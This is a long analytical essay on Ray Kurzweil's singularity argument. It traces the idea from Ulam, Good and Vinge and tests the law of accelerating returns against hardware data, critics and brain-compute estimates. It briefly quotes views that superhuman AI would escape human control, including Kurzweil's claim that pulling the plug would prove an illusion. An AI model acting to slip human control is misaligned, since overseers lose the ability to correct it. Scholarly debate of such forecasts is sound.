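# Ray Kurzweil's singularity argument and society's dependence on AI

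## What is the technological singularity, and what did Kurzweil add to the idea?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future time when technology, especially machine intelligence, changes so quickly or deeply that human life cannot continue in its present form. Its best-known advocate is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who dates it to about 2045 and expects people to live through it by merging with their machines. Other writers have used the word for different events, and not all of them share his optimism.

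Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Definitions differ a good deal, so a forecast of AGI means little unless the forecaster defines the term. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round of research. The "self" is a little misleading, because the improvement can come from several places. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes AI that improves software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a factory.

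### From an obituary to a NASA symposium

The earliest known use of "singularity" for a turn in human history is in an obituary that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote for his friend John von Neumann, who helped found game theory and the theory of computing. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

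The wording is Ulam's, from his report of a conversation, although Kurzweil later printed it in quotation marks as von Neumann's. Ulam put the remark straight after von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop caring about abstract science, and he did not mention intelligent machines in connection with it. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. Near an *essential* singularity, the function settles towards no value at all, not even infinity. It is unclear whether Ulam had the technical meaning in mind.

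The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He also thought that human survival depended on building it early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

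Vernor Vinge gave the idea its present name. He was a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University and, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*, a science-fiction writer from 1965 on. He first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, according to a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*. In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". There he complained, partly as a novelist, that if people were soon to create intelligences greater than their own, nobody could write a realistic story set more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war in between kept the world intelligible.

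A decade later he turned the complaint into an argument, at a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named four routes to it:

- computers that "wake up";
- large networks that do so together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent;
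- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge argued that people would have to discard their models of the future once something smarter than humans arrived, however it came about. He saw that arrival as the essence of the singularity, and thought von Neumann had still been picturing ordinary progress.

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. A "weakly" superhuman mind would be like ours but run a million times faster, while a "strongly" superhuman mind would differ in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of dog thoughts, run at high speed, would ever add up to one human insight. He quoted Good at length, including the condition about docility, but complained that Good had not pursued the disturbing conclusion that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

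### What Kurzweil changed

Kurzweil came to the subject from business. By 1991, he had founded several companies that worked on pattern recognition, music synthesis and speech recognition, according to TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today*. In his best-known book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he explains that he began forecasting as a practical aid. He had concluded in the 1970s that most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time, so an inventor should design for the components that will exist when the product is ready. He started to model how fast electronics, memory and communications were improving, and in the 1980s he began using the models to forecast decades ahead.

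Kurzweil developed the idea in a series of books. *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote in the 1980s, ended with machine intelligence becoming indistinguishable from human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. He admits that he found it hard to see any further at the time. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he tried to describe life after that point. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he set out his full argument and defined the Singularity as a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. The sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (June 2024), keeps his two main dates of 2029 for human-level machines and 2045 for the Singularity, according to *„Profetul” singularității*, an article by the Romanian news agency Mediafax.

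Vinge had already made parts of Kurzweil's argument. He based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he said that amplifying human intelligence was probably an easier route than pure AI, which is close to Kurzweil's idea of a merger of people and machines. Kurzweil added a general theory, the "law of accelerating returns", under which technology speeds up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. He claimed to derive a timetable from this law. He also made the merger central, whereas Vinge had listed it as one of four routes.

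That second change makes Kurzweil's account more hopeful than Vinge's. Vinge wrote that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived, and that physical extinction was possible. Kurzweil acknowledged that the technology could be used destructively, but held that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", since they would grow out of human civilisation and human brains. Near the front of his book, he also quoted Good's passage about the last invention, but ended the quotation just before the condition that the machine be docile.

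The reasons Kurzweil's version spread further than Vinge's are partly guesswork. Vinge had published a magazine column, some fiction and a conference paper. Kurzweil wrote long books for general readers, full of graphs and predicted dates, and promised those readers that they would be able to live as long as they wanted. The dates probably explain much of the difference, because they make good headlines. In 2011 a sentence in *The New Yorker*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, presented "the Singularity" as Kurzweil's expression and did not mention Vinge. In November 2026 Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* still included Kurzweil among the half-dozen executives, researchers and thinkers whose views it collected, alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

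### One word, three claims

By 2007, people used the word "singularity" loosely enough to irritate those who took it seriously. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studied the risks of advanced AI, sorted the discussion into three schools. Each school has a modest core claim and a much stronger version of it.

Kurzweil's school of thought is called *accelerating change*. Its core observation is that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. The strong version adds that this change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so a careful forecaster can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

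The *intelligence explosion* is Good's idea, and Yudkowsky called himself one of its advocates. Intelligence produces technology, and once technology produces greater intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Such a process need not follow a smooth curve.

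*The event horizon* is Vinge's version of the singularity, in which minds better than ours would make the future stranger than gadgets could. In the strong version, they make the future unpredictable, because we would have to be as intelligent as they are to predict what they would do. For example, anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, would move next would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue.

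Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong ones tend to contradict each other. His example was a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. This contradicts Vinge because it predicts what a greater mind will do, and it contradicts Good because machines that do their own research at machine speed should outpace the old curve. Kurzweil's 2005 book makes a similar forecast. He expects that by the end of the century the machine part of human thinking will outdo the unaided brain by a factor of "trillions of trillions".

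Kurzweil answers both complaints, though not equally well. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) granted that it is hard to see past the singularity but thought human powers of abstraction sufficient for "meaningful statements" about what lies beyond it. That seems fair for broad statements, but much less so for a multiplier with two dozen zeros. He treats the loop as part of the curve. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that his formula for acceleration predicts machines that redesign themselves, and that these machines are the reason the trend can continue after the pace becomes too quick for human engineers. This is consistent, but it assumes what is in dispute, because a curve drawn from machines that people designed does not establish how fast machines will improve when other machines design them.

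Evidence for one of these claims therefore need not support the others. If a fixed sum of money bought twice as much computation every year for the next twenty years, that would be strong evidence for Kurzweil's curve. It would not test Good's claim, because cheap computation does not show whether an AI researcher's first improvement makes the second easier or harder to find. It would not test Vinge's claim either, since the machines might be fast but still unintelligent. Vinge described a similar world as one in which no singularity occurs. Its hardware is very powerful, but nothing ever "wakes up", and hardware progress eventually levels off because nobody has managed to automate the design work.

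When Altman declared in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", he also described a single continuing exponential with no decisive tipping point. This is a claim about accelerating change, and it does not commit him to a runaway loop or to the view that prediction has failed.

### The thesis in five steps

Kurzweil's own case runs as a chain, and the dates he attached to it in 2005 are part of the argument:

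1. *Computing gets exponentially cheaper.* Price-performance, the computation per second that a fixed sum in constant dollars buys, doubles about every year. When one method of computing runs out, another takes over.
2. *Hardware reaches the capacity of the human brain.* Supercomputers get there by about 2010 and machines the size of a personal computer by about 2020.
3. *Software follows.* Brain scanners improve exponentially as well, so researchers can work out the brain's principles of operation and copy them. Effective software models of human intelligence exist by the mid-2020s.
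4. *Machines match humans by 2029.* The sign is a computer that passes the Turing test, in which a person converses by text and cannot tell the machine from a human being. Such a machine adds to human abilities the old strengths of computers, such as exact memory, speed and the power to copy a skill from one machine to another.
5. *People merge with machines by 2045.* Microscopic robots enter the brain through its capillaries and link it to computers outside.

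In the last step, Kurzweil treats biological intelligence as fixed and the machine part as doubling at least once a year. If the machine part starts at a thousandth of the biological part, it matches it after about ten doublings and is about a thousand times larger after ten more. The person's thinking is then overwhelmingly nonbiological, and would eventually become so from any starting point. Twenty doublings multiply a quantity by roughly a million, and Kurzweil told *The Guardian*, in an interview that Mediafax cites, that people would expand their intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

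A reader can accept some steps of Kurzweil's argument and reject others. Someone might accept the price-performance figures but doubt that cheaper computing will produce a mind. Human-level AI could also arrive when Kurzweil predicts without robots in the bloodstream, because that fifth step requires advances in medicine and molecular engineering that cheaper chips do not guarantee.

The fourth step is also less clearly defined than its date. In 2005 the test was conversation. *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), a March profile from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, also gives 2029 as Kurzweil's year for the Turing test, but it describes AGI as a computer that does any job or task a person can do, only better and faster. Mediafax gives 2029 as the year computers reach human-level intelligence. A program could pass for human in a chat and still be unable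 to do most jobs, so whether the 2029 prediction comes true depends on which of these achievements one takes him to have predicted.

Kurzweil says explicitly that growth rates stay finite through the Singularity, despite its name. A quantity that doubles every year has a finite value in 2045 and in every year after it, unlike the function 1/x, which has no value at zero. In his account, history only appears to break because unenhanced people cannot keep up. He asks the reader to imagine a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. One calendar year would be like a millennium to them, so they would see steady progress where an unenhanced observer would see an explosion.

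Kurzweil's date of 2045 is a judgement about when progress will become too fast for unenhanced humans to follow, not a special point on the curve as zero is for 1/x. In his account, people can keep up by enhancing themselves. He was blunter about those who remain unenhanced in his 2001 essay, where he wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control" and that the belief that we can pull the plug would prove an illusion.

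## What is the law of accelerating returns, and does it hold?

The first step of Kurzweil's argument is that computing keeps getting cheaper, which he bases on his law of accelerating returns. He applies the law to every evolutionary process, from the first cells to the microchip. Computing is the only case where he turns it into a formula that gives a number for every year, so it is the best place to test the law.

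### Better tools, more money, new methods

The core of the law of accelerating returns is that a better tool shortens the time it takes to build the next one. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By the time Kurzweil wrote *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004), they used computers that worked out many details of the next design automatically. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, so the rate of growth itself increases.

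Kurzweil sees the same pattern in biology. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the new body plans of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took a few hundred thousand. Technology then began to advance faster than genes evolved. He estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate.

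Kurzweil calls a method of computing a paradigm, and he argues that long-run exponential growth in computing comes from a succession of paradigms, not from any single one improving for ever. Each paradigm follows an S-curve: slow growth, then rapid growth, then a levelling off as the method approaches its limits. As it levels off, money moves into finding a replacement, which by then is usually already in use somewhere. In the 1950s, for example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer shrink them and keep the vacuum. By about 1960, the transistor already had a strong market in portable radios.

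Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of 49 famous calculators and computers from the twentieth century, which plots the instructions per second each delivered for $1,000 in constant dollars. It covers five paradigms: electromechanical calculators (beginning with those of the 1890 US census), relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but he found that the line curved upwards. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

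Instructions per second are only part of what a computer's owner pays for. A commenter on John Q (2005), *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a blog post by the Australian economist John Quiggin, wrote that his company had sold image-processing software to printers for thirteen years, and that his customers' work got twice as fast about once a decade. Memory, disks and the connections between them had not kept up with processors. The chart can therefore be right about processors and still overstate how much the improvement was worth to him.

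### From the feedback loop to a formula

Kurzweil's mathematical model starts with two quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, so that twice the knowledge gives twice the power. He also assumes that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V, since people use computers to design computers. With a and b as constants:

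V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. Anything that grows at a rate proportional to its size grows exponentially, as money does at compound interest, so W = W₀e^(abt). V is proportional to W, so both are ordinary exponentials with the same fixed doubling time.

To explain the upward curve, Kurzweil brings in N, the amount spent on computation, and assumes that it also grows exponentially, as e^(gt). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to all the computing being done, which is N times V. The growth equation becomes dW/dt = ab·e^(gt)·W, in which the percentage growth rate rises exponentially instead of staying fixed. Its solution is

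W = W₀ exp[(ab/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, because the exponent contains another exponential.

At this point in his 2001 essay, Kurzweil printed a different formula, (C^(pt))^(qt), which he called a double exponential. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals C^(pqt²). Its logarithm grows like 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, whereas the logarithm of a double exponential grows like 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. This algebraic error does little harm to his argument, because his premises do lead to a double exponential when solved correctly.

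Neither curve reaches infinity at a finite date, because Kurzweil's growth rate rises only with time. To reach infinity at a finite date, a curve's growth rate would have to rise with W itself, as in dW/dt = W².

### The formula against the hardware

The formula that Kurzweil fitted to his twentieth-century data is a true double exponential:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

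For 2000, the exponent on 3.4 is 1, so the right-hand side is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, which corresponds to about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The same calculation gives the values for other years, and the slope of the curve gives the doubling time.

| Year | Logarithm | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −5.0 | 0.00001 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 0.1 | about 1 | 2.2 |
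| 2000 | 9.4 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 16.0 | 11 million billion | 0.91 |
| 2026 | 17.0 | 110 million billion | 0.88 |
| 2045 | 24.4 | 2.4 trillion trillion | 0.70 |

Kurzweil derived his dates for hardware milestones from this curve. Using his own estimate of the brain's computing capacity, he expected $1,000 to buy the equivalent of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains combined around 2049.

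Hardware in 2023 fell well short of the formula's prediction. The latest machine in Kurzweil's list in *The Singularity Is Nearer* is Google's TPU v5e, an AI chip that performs about 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000. The formula gives about 80 times as much, or about 50 times as much after allowing for inflation since 2001. With or without that adjustment, the 2023 chip roughly matched the formula's prediction for 2017.

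The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a calculation. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training AI in 2023, cost about $30,000. It performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, half as many on 16-bit numbers, and only about 7 × 10^13 on ordinary 32-bit numbers outside its specialised units. Per $1,000, its 8-bit speed is about 160 times below the formula's value, and its 32-bit speed is nearly 5,000 times below. The 8-bit comparison is fairer because Kurzweil stated that his values from 2000 onwards assume the calculations used in neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones.

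Growth has therefore remained exponential but has stopped accelerating. The Google chip's figure is about 50,000 times the formula's value for 2000, which is nearly sixteen doublings in twenty-three years, or one every year and a half. The formula predicted twenty-two doublings over that period. Part of the actual gain came from switching to less precise arithmetic.

Kurzweil reasonably pointed out that small misses of this sort matter little, because on such a steep curve an error of a few orders of magnitude moves a date by only a few years. An error in the doubling time is more serious because the gap keeps widening. If computing power per dollar continues to double every eighteen months, by 2049 it will be about one ten-millionth of what he projected.

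His model has another problem, which follows from his own numbers. It makes the growth rate of computing power proportional to the amount spent on computation, and in his fitted formula that rate is 3.4 times as high in 2000 as in 1900. Spending should therefore have risen 3.4-fold over the century. It actually rose far more, from the price of some tabulating machines to the revenue of one of the world's largest industries. The extra spending evidently produced much less acceleration than the model predicts. The most likely explanation is that the model wrongly assumes a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. Economists cited in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

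### Does every exponential end in an S-curve?

A more general objection is that all such curves eventually flatten. Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a business forecaster, bases this objection on the logistic curve, the simplest kind of S-curve, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). Growth on this curve is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come, as with rabbits multiplying in a fenced field. While the rabbits are few, the curve is practically identical to an exponential. By the time the two differ by 15 per cent, the process has reached about 13 per cent of its ceiling, and the ceiling is only about seven times the level at that point.

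Modis also objects to Kurzweil's talk of a "knee", where an exponential suddenly turns upwards. An exponential has no such point. It is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and on an ordinary scale the position of the apparent bend depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Kurzweil's favourite illustration has the same weakness. He retells the story of the inventor of chess, who asked his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square and twice as many on each square after that. Kurzweil says computing had completed about 32 doublings by 2001 and was entering the second half of the board. But growth does not change character there, because every square after the first holds one grain more than all the earlier squares combined.

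Kurzweil partly concedes the point, since he says the break in history is only apparent. Modis then interprets the knee of the curve more charitably, as the moment when growth begins to affect society seriously. He places that moment at 7 to 13 per cent of the final ceiling for American oil production, transistor counts and world population. That would leave room for at most a fourteenfold increase, far too little for a Singularity.

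Kurzweil answers the S-curve objection by pointing to the chain of paradigms. He accepts that matter and energy limit how long the chain can continue, but says we will not approach those limits this century. In the comments on *Singularity draft review* (2005), Quiggin's review of the book, a defender of Kurzweil cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that known physical laws would let a one-kilogram, one-litre computer perform about 10^50 calculations per second. This refutes the claim that physics forbids Kurzweil's curve, but it does not show that engineers will find a way to keep up with the curve or that anyone will pay for the work.

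Modis also responds to the chain, arguing that successive S-curves themselves trace out a larger S-curve, which has its own ceiling. He proposes locating the present on this larger curve by the length of product generations, which are short near the bottom, longest around the middle and short again near the top. Shrinking life cycles late in the curve are therefore a sign of exhaustion. The method is ingenious, but it doesn't help a critic of Kurzweil's chart, because integrated circuits have lasted far longer than relays, vacuum tubes or separate transistors did, and by Modis's rule lengthening generations belong to the lower half of the curve.

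His own forecasts from this method have done badly:

- *Internet use.* He expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent, and the American share at 72 per cent. Most of the world is now online, and more than nine in ten Americans are.
- *Transistors.* He allowed at most an eightfold further rise in the number per processor, from a level of about three billion in 2012. The H100 has 80 billion.
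- *Windows.* He took the shrinking gaps between Microsoft's operating systems after Windows XP as evidence that the technology was nearing its end. Windows 10 then went longer without a successor than XP had.

Nobody can read the ceiling of an S-curve off its early part, so Modis's method cannot locate the ceiling on computing, though he is surely right that there is one. When he fits a curve to world population in the twentieth century, it levels off at the familiar figure of around ten billion. When he fits one to the last two thousand years, it gives a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people by the year 2700, with an uncertainty that he puts at up to 75 per cent.

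The chain of paradigms rests on four transitions, and it is unclear whether that makes it a law. Kurzweil expected a fifth transition soon. He predicted that Moore's law would "die a dignified death no later than the year 2019" and give way to three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. In an essay he chose to reprint in *celebrating* (2020), a selection for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, he also said that the new machines would be massively parallel, like the brain. He was right about the parallelism, since AI chips gain most of their speed by doing thousands of calculations at once. But they are still silicon integrated circuits, with some stacked memory. The theory has no rule for deciding whether they are a sixth paradigm or a late stage of the fifth, so its defenders can name the new paradigm afterwards, which makes the law hard to refute.

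### Counting the milestones of history

Kurzweil supports the wider law, which covers all evolution, with charts of historical events. They plot the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, on logarithmic axes. The origin of life, the wheel and the personal computer fall close to a straight line, and the gaps shrink steadily towards the present.

Readers may suspect that Kurzweil chose the events to fit the line. One commenter under Quiggin's first post, who had seen such a chart in *New Scientist*, thought it showed a parochial attitude to the universe and to human society. Kurzweil can answer that he relied on lists other people had compiled. According to Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, four of the charts in Kurzweil's book present the data behind 28 milestones that Modis had assembled from thirteen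 sources.

Independent lists protect against one person's bias, but not against a bias that all the compilers share. They all live in the present, and people remember recent events better than remote ones. Modis saw this problem in his own data. Someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone would know of Facebook in a thousand years. He argued that if importance fades with distance in time, this alone would produce the pattern for an observer at any date.

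The arithmetic supports him. Suppose the gap between each event people remember and the next is about half the time that has passed since the earlier one. An event 1,000 years ago is then followed by one 500 years ago, another 250 years ago, and so on up to last week. Plotted in Kurzweil's way, these events form a straight line that ends at the present. A historian in 1900 who remembered events in the same pattern would have drawn the same line ending at 1900.

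Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, explains why he still trusts the milestones. He thinks that a handful of the most important events would not be lost with time, and that the shape of his curve depends mostly on the six since the Renaissance, a period short enough for little to have been lost. This is a fair defence of the older events, but a weaker one of the recent events, whose importance nobody can yet judge with hindsight.

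Modis tried to forecast future milestones from the list. He assumed that all the milestones are equally important, and defined importance as the complexity an event adds multiplied by the time until the next one, so a shorter gap means more added complexity. He then fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the results. The exponential, which he took to be the singularity hypothesis, predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. The logistic predicted the next two in 2033 and 2078. Since he saw nothing after the 1990s comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy, he concluded that the exponential had failed.

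He has since changed the list. The 2025 paper covers only human history, draws partly on 25 milestones that ChatGPT supplied and he edited, and counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone equal to the internet. That milestone came fourteen years later than the exponential curve predicted and ten years earlier than the logistic curve predicted, so it favours neither by much. He now expects the next one around 2050 to 2052. The verdict depended on whether one man judged that something momentous had happened, so the episode is better evidence about the method than about either curve.

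The test also has a mathematical flaw. Modis's curve is exponential in the number of the milestone, not in time. Each gap between milestones is a little under half the previous one, so the gaps add up to a finite total, and the curve predicts infinitely many milestones by about 2022. Kurzweil's law makes no such prediction, so its failure does not count against him.

The historian Michael Bess makes a similar mistake in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*. Kurzweil had written that the whole twentieth century achieved about as much as twenty years at the pace of 2000, and that people would do as much again in fourteen years, and then again in seven. Bess keeps halving the interval. After fifteen rounds, about twenty-seven years on, a century's achievements fit into roughly eight hours, which he rightly calls absurd. But a rate of progress that doubles every decade does not halve the interval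 each time. Starting from 2000, successive blocks of that much progress take about 12.6, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The first two are close to Kurzweil's fourteen and seven, but after that the intervals shrink more and more slowly. By 2045 each block would take about eleven months. This is still an extraordinary claim, but it implies very fast progress over the century rather than infinite progress.

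### Does anything outside computing accelerate?

Kurzweil says the law covers all technology but can be measured precisely only in information-based technologies. His examples include DNA sequencing, wireless communication, computer memory and the shrinking of components. In a summary on his blog, The Technium, Kevin Kelly likewise described the acceleration as occurring in most kinds of information-driven innovation, from genomics to commerce. The restriction matters because people spend much of their lives and income on things other than information.

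Quiggin noted that his copy of *The Singularity Is Near* took six weeks to reach Australia, about as long as a steamship would have needed to bring a book to his great-grandfather. A commenter objected that publishing contracts, not slow ships, caused the delay, and that a legal download would have taken minutes. Quiggin's broader observation is more convincing, that the average American in 2005 spent more time in the car getting to work and to the shops than a generation earlier, and in many cases travelled more slowly.

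The commentator Freddie deBoer, in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, dates the great transformation of daily life to between about 1870 and 1970. In 1900, 100 of every 1,000 American infants died before their first birthday. That number fell to about 30 by 1950 and about 20 by 1970, and it is a little under 6 now. Food took about half of a household's budget in 1870 and about 15 per cent in 1970. Most of these enormous changes came before the microchip. But infant mortality is weak evidence against acceleration, because it cannot fall below zero and progress has to look slower as it nears that limit. DeBoer anticipates this objection. The stronger version of his point is that computing, despite its growth, has not yet started another transformation on the same scale.

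Kurzweil argues that the other sectors will catch up once they become information technologies. For example, slow ships will no longer matter if tiny machines can assemble goods from atoms. Quiggin found this unconvincing in 2005. More generally, Kurzweil is answering evidence about the present with a forecast that depends on the law in dispute.

Output per worker is a better test because it includes gains from every source. William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, looked for signs of an approaching economic singularity in a 2015 paper. A forum post, *Economics Nobel Prize winner sees no singularity on the horizon* (C C, 2018), reproduces part of the magazine IEEE Spectrum's account of the paper. Nordhaus reasoned that as a singularity approached, technology would replace human labour faster and faster, and productivity would surge. He found instead that productivity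 had been sluggish for a long time, and he saw no systematic rise in unemployment. The productivity finding is stronger evidence, since unemployment may not rise if displaced workers find other jobs. The paper predates the current generation of AI, so it can show only that the first seventy years of electronic computing did not push the economy into runaway growth.

Modis reached a similar conclusion from American GDP. Kurzweil had cited a high correlation as evidence that GDP grew exponentially. Modis replied that any two sloping straight lines correlate perfectly, even when one is nearly flat and the other nearly vertical. By a stricter measure, a logistic curve fit the data about three times better than an exponential.

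Quiggin argued in 2005 that whether a thousandfold improvement in computing changes the economy depends on how demand responds to falling prices. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If the price of computation halves and the elasticity is 1, people buy twice as much and spend the same total. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41 per cent more. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only 1.4 times as much and spend 29 per cent less. Ten halvings multiply spending by 32 if the elasticity is 1.5 and divide it by 32 if the elasticity is 0.5.

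The same trend in computer hardware could lead to two different futures. In one, computers keep doing much the same things at almost no cost, their contribution to growth fades, and the rest of the economy continues at its own pace. In the other, digital methods take over one activity after another, and each then improves as fast as computing does. Quiggin's example was communications, where productivity grew by 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades until the growth rate jumped to about 70 per cent around 1990. He thought a few years of such growth across the whole economy would make most current economic calculations irrelevant, even if it fell short of a Singularity.

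Growth stays at its familiar rate of about 3 per cent a year only if the elasticity is very close to 1. Economists call this a knife-edge and tend to distrust it, but Quiggin suggested why it might hold. Many problems may resemble weather forecasting, in which each equal improvement requires multiplying the amount of computation. In that case, exponentially cheaper computing produces only steady progress. At the time, he thought the elasticity was a little above 1.

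Kurzweil assumed that spending on computation grows. If spending instead depends on price, as Quiggin proposes, then the price elasticity of demand, ε, determines how fast knowledge grows in Kurzweil's model. Since the price of a calculation falls as V rises, spending changes in proportion to V^(ε − 1), and the equation for knowledge becomes dW/dt ∝ W^ε. Growth is exponential when ε is 1 and slower than any exponential when ε is below 1. When ε is above 1, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which Kurzweil does not predict. That growth could not continue indefinitely, because spending cannot exceed the income of the whole economy. In this combined model, the acceleration in the law of accelerating returns depends on demand for computing as well as on how well engineers build it.

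Quiggin returned to the subject in 2026, when economists were arguing about how AI would affect growth. In October he republished the old review as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), remarking that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away. In November he posted it again as *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), with an introduction that applies the elasticity to tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. Tokens were getting much cheaper and demand for them was rising fast, but he asked whether it would rise fast enough to produce the revenue that data-centre builders expected. If superhuman agents appeared, he argued, AI would take over the economy. If AI transformed only some fields, such as coding and mathematics, society would still benefit greatly, but most of the money invested in data centres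 would be lost. He thought the second outcome looked slightly more plausible, and linked to a chart of flattening spending on tokens, but said nobody could tell for sure.

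## Does enough computing power give human-level intelligence?

Kurzweil's second step is that computers will match the capacity of the human brain, so he needs a figure for that capacity. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil multiplied three rough estimates:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

Kurzweil assumes that the brain does most of its computing at the connections between neurons. A neuron adds up the signals it receives, giving more weight to those from strong connections, and fires if the total is high enough. He counts each weighted signal as one calculation.

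Kurzweil's three figures are all uncertain, but their errors partly cancel. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, slightly fewer than he assumed. Neuroscientists often estimate several thousand connections per neuron, well over his figure. Most neurons fire about once a second on average, far below his figure of 200. He called the total "conservatively high".

A larger uncertainty is how much of the brain's biology a machine has to reproduce. If only the end result matters, engineers may find a way to get it with less computation. Kurzweil cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that an efficient simulation needs about a thousandth of the neurons' theoretical computing power, which would lower the requirement to 2 × 10^13 calculations per second. If the chemistry inside each neuron matters, the requirement goes up. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used 10^16 for a machine that does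 what the brain does and 10^19 for a detailed copy of one person's brain.

Joseph Carlsmith made the most thorough later estimate in a 2020 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He thought 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent. Kurzweil's 2001 figure is twenty times Carlsmith's central estimate and well within his range.

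Kurzweil says that errors of this size would also barely change the date, and he estimates that a factor of 100 would delay it by about six years. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, so the delay depends on the doubling time. The table uses three doubling times: one year, from his 2001 essay; sixteen months, from his figure for digital computing in *The Singularity is Nearer*; and about eighteen months, based on his own hardware data for 2000 to 2023.

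| Brain needs more computing by a factor of | Delay if power doubles every 12 months | Every 16 months | Every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 years | 8.9 years | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 13 years | 15 years |
| 1,000,000 | 20 years | 27 years | 30 years |

Kurzweil is right that underestimating the brain's computing power a hundredfold would delay the hardware by a decade at most. But Carlsmith's upper estimate is a million times his central one, and an error of that size would delay the hardware by a generation.

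### Hardware with nothing to run

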